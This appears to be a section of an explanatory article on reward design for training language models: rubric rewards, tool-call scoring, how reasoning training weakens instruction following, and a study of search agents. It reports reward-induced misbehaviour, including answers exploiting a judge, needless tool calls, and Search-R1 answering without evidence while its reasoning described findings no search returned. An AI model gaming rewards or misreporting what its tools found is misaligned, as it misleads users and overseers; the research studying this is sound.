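Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined reward as a good balance, with slightly lower scores on instruction following, but on IFBench the model lost about three quarters of its gain. This may be partly because the run had only 1,100 training steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run.

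Another possible reason is that the reward formula can favour an answer that breaks a constraint over one that breaks none. Suppose a prompt has two constraints, each worth one point. An answer that meets only one but scores above the reward model's threshold earns 2, while an answer that meets both but scores below the threshold earns 1.5. Earlier studies of reward models could only suggest this competition between preference and constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues did not test whether it caused the lower score.

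### Rubrics for what code can't check

Code can't check whether a report suits its audience or whether a schedule meets a condition mentioned in passing. For such requirements, trainers use a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a language model judges one at a time.

*VerIF* (2025) combines checks by code with checks by a judging model. A model trained this way scored 84.5 percent on IFEval and 72 percent on CFBench, another test of constraints. The scores were 76.2 and 73 percent without the code checks, and 74.7 and 59 percent without the judging model. The judging model evidently helped even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint.

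Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write the rubrics. Each prompt is a professional task, such as drafting a business document or making a schedule, with 10 to 40 criteria. If an answer meets a share $q$ of the required criteria and a share $b$ of the bonus criteria, and violates a share $v$ of the penalty criteria, its reward is

$$r = q + \alpha b - \beta v.$$

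The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the bonuses and penalties. For instruction following, the researchers set both to zero, so the reward was just the share of criteria met. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria then gets a much higher reward than one that meets 15, so the answers in a group can be compared by reward even when none is perfect.

A badly worded criterion can train a model to do the wrong thing. In one case, the judge decided that a poem broke a rule against alliteration because it contained the words "his heart". The experts therefore tested each criterion on a sample answer, then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. They also had to work out what the user wanted. For example, someone who asks for help with their Spanish and fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish doesn't need a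 list of beginner's vocabulary.

After training on about 900 such prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B met 73.4 percent of criteria on new prompts from the same collection, up from 57.9 percent. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger met 73.9 percent without this training. The training prompts were all single requests, but the largest gain came on a test of remembering instructions over a conversation, where the score rose from 23.6 to 45.7 percent. The score for following system prompts rose from 22.5 to 34.9 percent.

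Training on rubrics also improved agents. GLM 4.6, a larger model, trained on customer-support work in a simulated company. Its score on τ²-Bench retail tasks, which it had not trained on, rose from 68.7 to 76.1 percent, and its score on parallel function calls in the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 91 to 95.5 percent.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data. Their instruction-following results come from a single training run, and they read only a sample of the answers when checking for ones that exploited the judge. The reward also gives partial credit, so a model can meet a higher share of criteria without fully satisfying many prompts. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 73.4 percent of them would meet all 19 criteria of a typical prompt about 0.3 percent of the time.

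Current models also fall well short of complete success. On the public version of the test in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 40.4 percent of tasks, GPT-5.5 on 38.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.9 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 4.9 percent, so far below GPT-5.5 that the test settings may explain part of the difference.

### Rewards for tool calls and the habits they create

Tool calls are easier to check than prose when the trainer has a correct call to compare against. Qian and colleagues' reward gives one point if the output has the required parts in the right order. It then adds a score from −3 to 3 for how closely the tool names, argument names and argument values match the correct call.

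Suppose the server agent should call `stop_process` with process number 4127 and "gentle". The correct call earns 4 points. If the agent writes "force" instead, it matches three of the four scored items, so it earns $6 \times \tfrac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$ for the match and 2.5 in total. It would also earn 2.5 for the right mode with the wrong process number, although stopping the wrong process could do far more damage. A graded reward helps a model that rarely gets everything right, but it measures how closely a call matches the correct one, not how serious a mistake is.

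The researchers trained on 4,000 examples. In a quarter of them, tools and arguments had random names, so the model had to read the descriptions instead of relying on familiar names. The table gives overall accuracy on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard, which isn't comparable with the version 4 scores given earlier.

| Model | Before training (%) | After imitating the examples (%) | After GRPO (%) |
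|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

GRPO did better than imitation for the Qwen models but not for Llama. It also made the smallest Qwen model call tools too readily, though nobody had asked for needless calls or expressed a preference for them. That model correctly avoided irrelevant tools 82.5 percent of the time before training, 56.4 percent afterwards, and only 4.5 percent when the researchers also rewarded longer reasoning. The length reward also made the 3B model somewhat worse at avoiding irrelevant tools, but Llama barely changed.

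*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that can crop and enlarge images. When the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool, the model used the tool much more, both on questions where it needed help and on questions it could already answer alone. The group formula makes this plausible, because when all the answers to an easy question are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference.

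Later work has tried other rewards for tool calls. According to *MATCH* (2026), one method gives credit only for a fully correct result, another changes how strictly it scores partial matches as training goes on, and a third subtracts points for unnecessary calls.

### When training for reasoning weakens obedience

Most verifiable rewards for reasoning depend only on whether the final answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. A model that ignores a word limit gets the same reward as one that follows it, so training does not reinforce following the limit.

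In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three checkable constraints each. Qwen3-14B did best, meeting all the constraints on 50.7 percent of problems. Many models also solved fewer problems when they had constraints to follow.

To test whether training caused the models' failure to follow instructions, the researchers trained four base models on about 40,000 maths problems or on worked solutions to some of them. After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions on 7.6 percent of the test problems, down from 16 percent, while its average maths score rose from 13.6 to 32.8 percent. Reinforcement learning alone reduced instruction-following less, to 10.5 percent.

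The evidence is weaker for the other three models, which obeyed on at most 10 percent of problems before training and on only 5 to 9 fewer of the 420 problems after both stages. The loss also depended on the reward. When the trainers added a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 14.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Even a small reward for format may preserve some obedience, though the same bonus did little for the two models specialized in maths.

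Some failures seem to happen because the model forgets the constraint. When the researchers repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, so the model had been able to comply on many of the problems where it failed. However, its maths accuracy fell from 70 to 63.8 percent.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) mostly tested the effect of telling already trained models to reason step by step, rather than the effect of training. Step-by-step reasoning lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models, with Llama 3 8B's score dropping from 75.2 to 59 percent. It often led models to add helpful explanations that broke a constraint, although it also helped them with structured formats such as JSON.

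The differences were much smaller for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6 percent without its thinking mode and 90.2 percent with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2 percent, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent. Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well after longer reasoning, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and instruction following.

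Newer models often follow constraints better when they reason, as Qwen3.5 27B did on ComplexIF. This result counts against the idea that reasoning and obedience must conflict, as does the IFBench experiment, in which models learned to reason while the reward depended on meeting the constraints. But the ComplexIF result doesn't show whether reasoning training still weakens obedience, because it compares one finished model with its reasoning on and off.

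Instruction tuning can also damage reasoning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) gave nine-billion-parameter models a round of instruction tuning after they had learned to reason. All the models tested stopped reasoning unprompted, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. They had mostly kept the ability, since one more training update raised the accuracy of one badly affected model from 59.3 to 84.7 percent.

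### A reward that never pays for "unknown"

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when a search tool reports no results. They took 557 questions and deleted every passage in a Wikipedia index that could answer them. The tool then returned a message that it had no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. In a separate test, they used an ordinary tool that returned irrelevant passages, and added a sentence to the system prompt instructing the agent to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence.

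| Agents | Answered "unknown" with the ordinary tool (%) | When the tool reported finding nothing (%) | When the prompt required evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 83.7 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 17.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | under 1 | not tested |

Search-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to answer questions with a search tool. Training rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference. After the tool returned no results, the model searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72 percent of the wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

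The group formula shows how such a reward can create this habit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and "unknown" is never the reference answer. If one of four answers is a lucky guess, its advantage is +1.73. The other three get −0.58 each, whether they are wrong guesses or "unknown". Since no answer can earn less than zero, "unknown" can never score above the group average, so training never directly rewards it and can make guessing more likely.

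A program that checks facts can train a model to prefer guessing, even without any human preference for confident answers, just as a reward model can train it to prefer lists or friendly openings. To count as a trained preference, the habit must also persist against an instruction. When the tool's message also suggested answering "unknown", Search-R1 did so in only 4 to 5 percent of cases.

The evidence that the reward caused this is incomplete, because Chandradevan and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-7B without the search training. Search-R1 also kept its own prompt, while the other agents had a system prompt with an instruction to write "unknown" if they could not answer. Some of the difference could come from that instruction.

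The Claude results have a different explanation. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could often answer from memory. After the tool reported finding nothing, they still answered 39 percent of the questions correctly without any supporting passage. Under the usual prompt, the agent had to reply "unknown" only if it could not answer, so a correct answer from memory followed the instructions. The models may also treat a tool's message as less authoritative than the system prompt, which is sensible because an attacker can plant text in search results.

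Even under the stricter prompt, which ruled out answers without evidence in the search results, the two models answered about two thirds of the questions. For the rest, they wrote "unknown" or gave no final answer. The prompt told the agent not to "guess", and a model may not treat a remembered fact as a guess, which may explain some of the answers it did give. Anthropic's rewards are not public, so the experiment can't show whether a similar reward for correct answers is responsible.

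Trainers can change the reward for models whose weights are available. Chandradevan and colleagues cite work in which further training, including reinforcement learning that accounts for abstention, taught search agents to abstain when evidence was missing.
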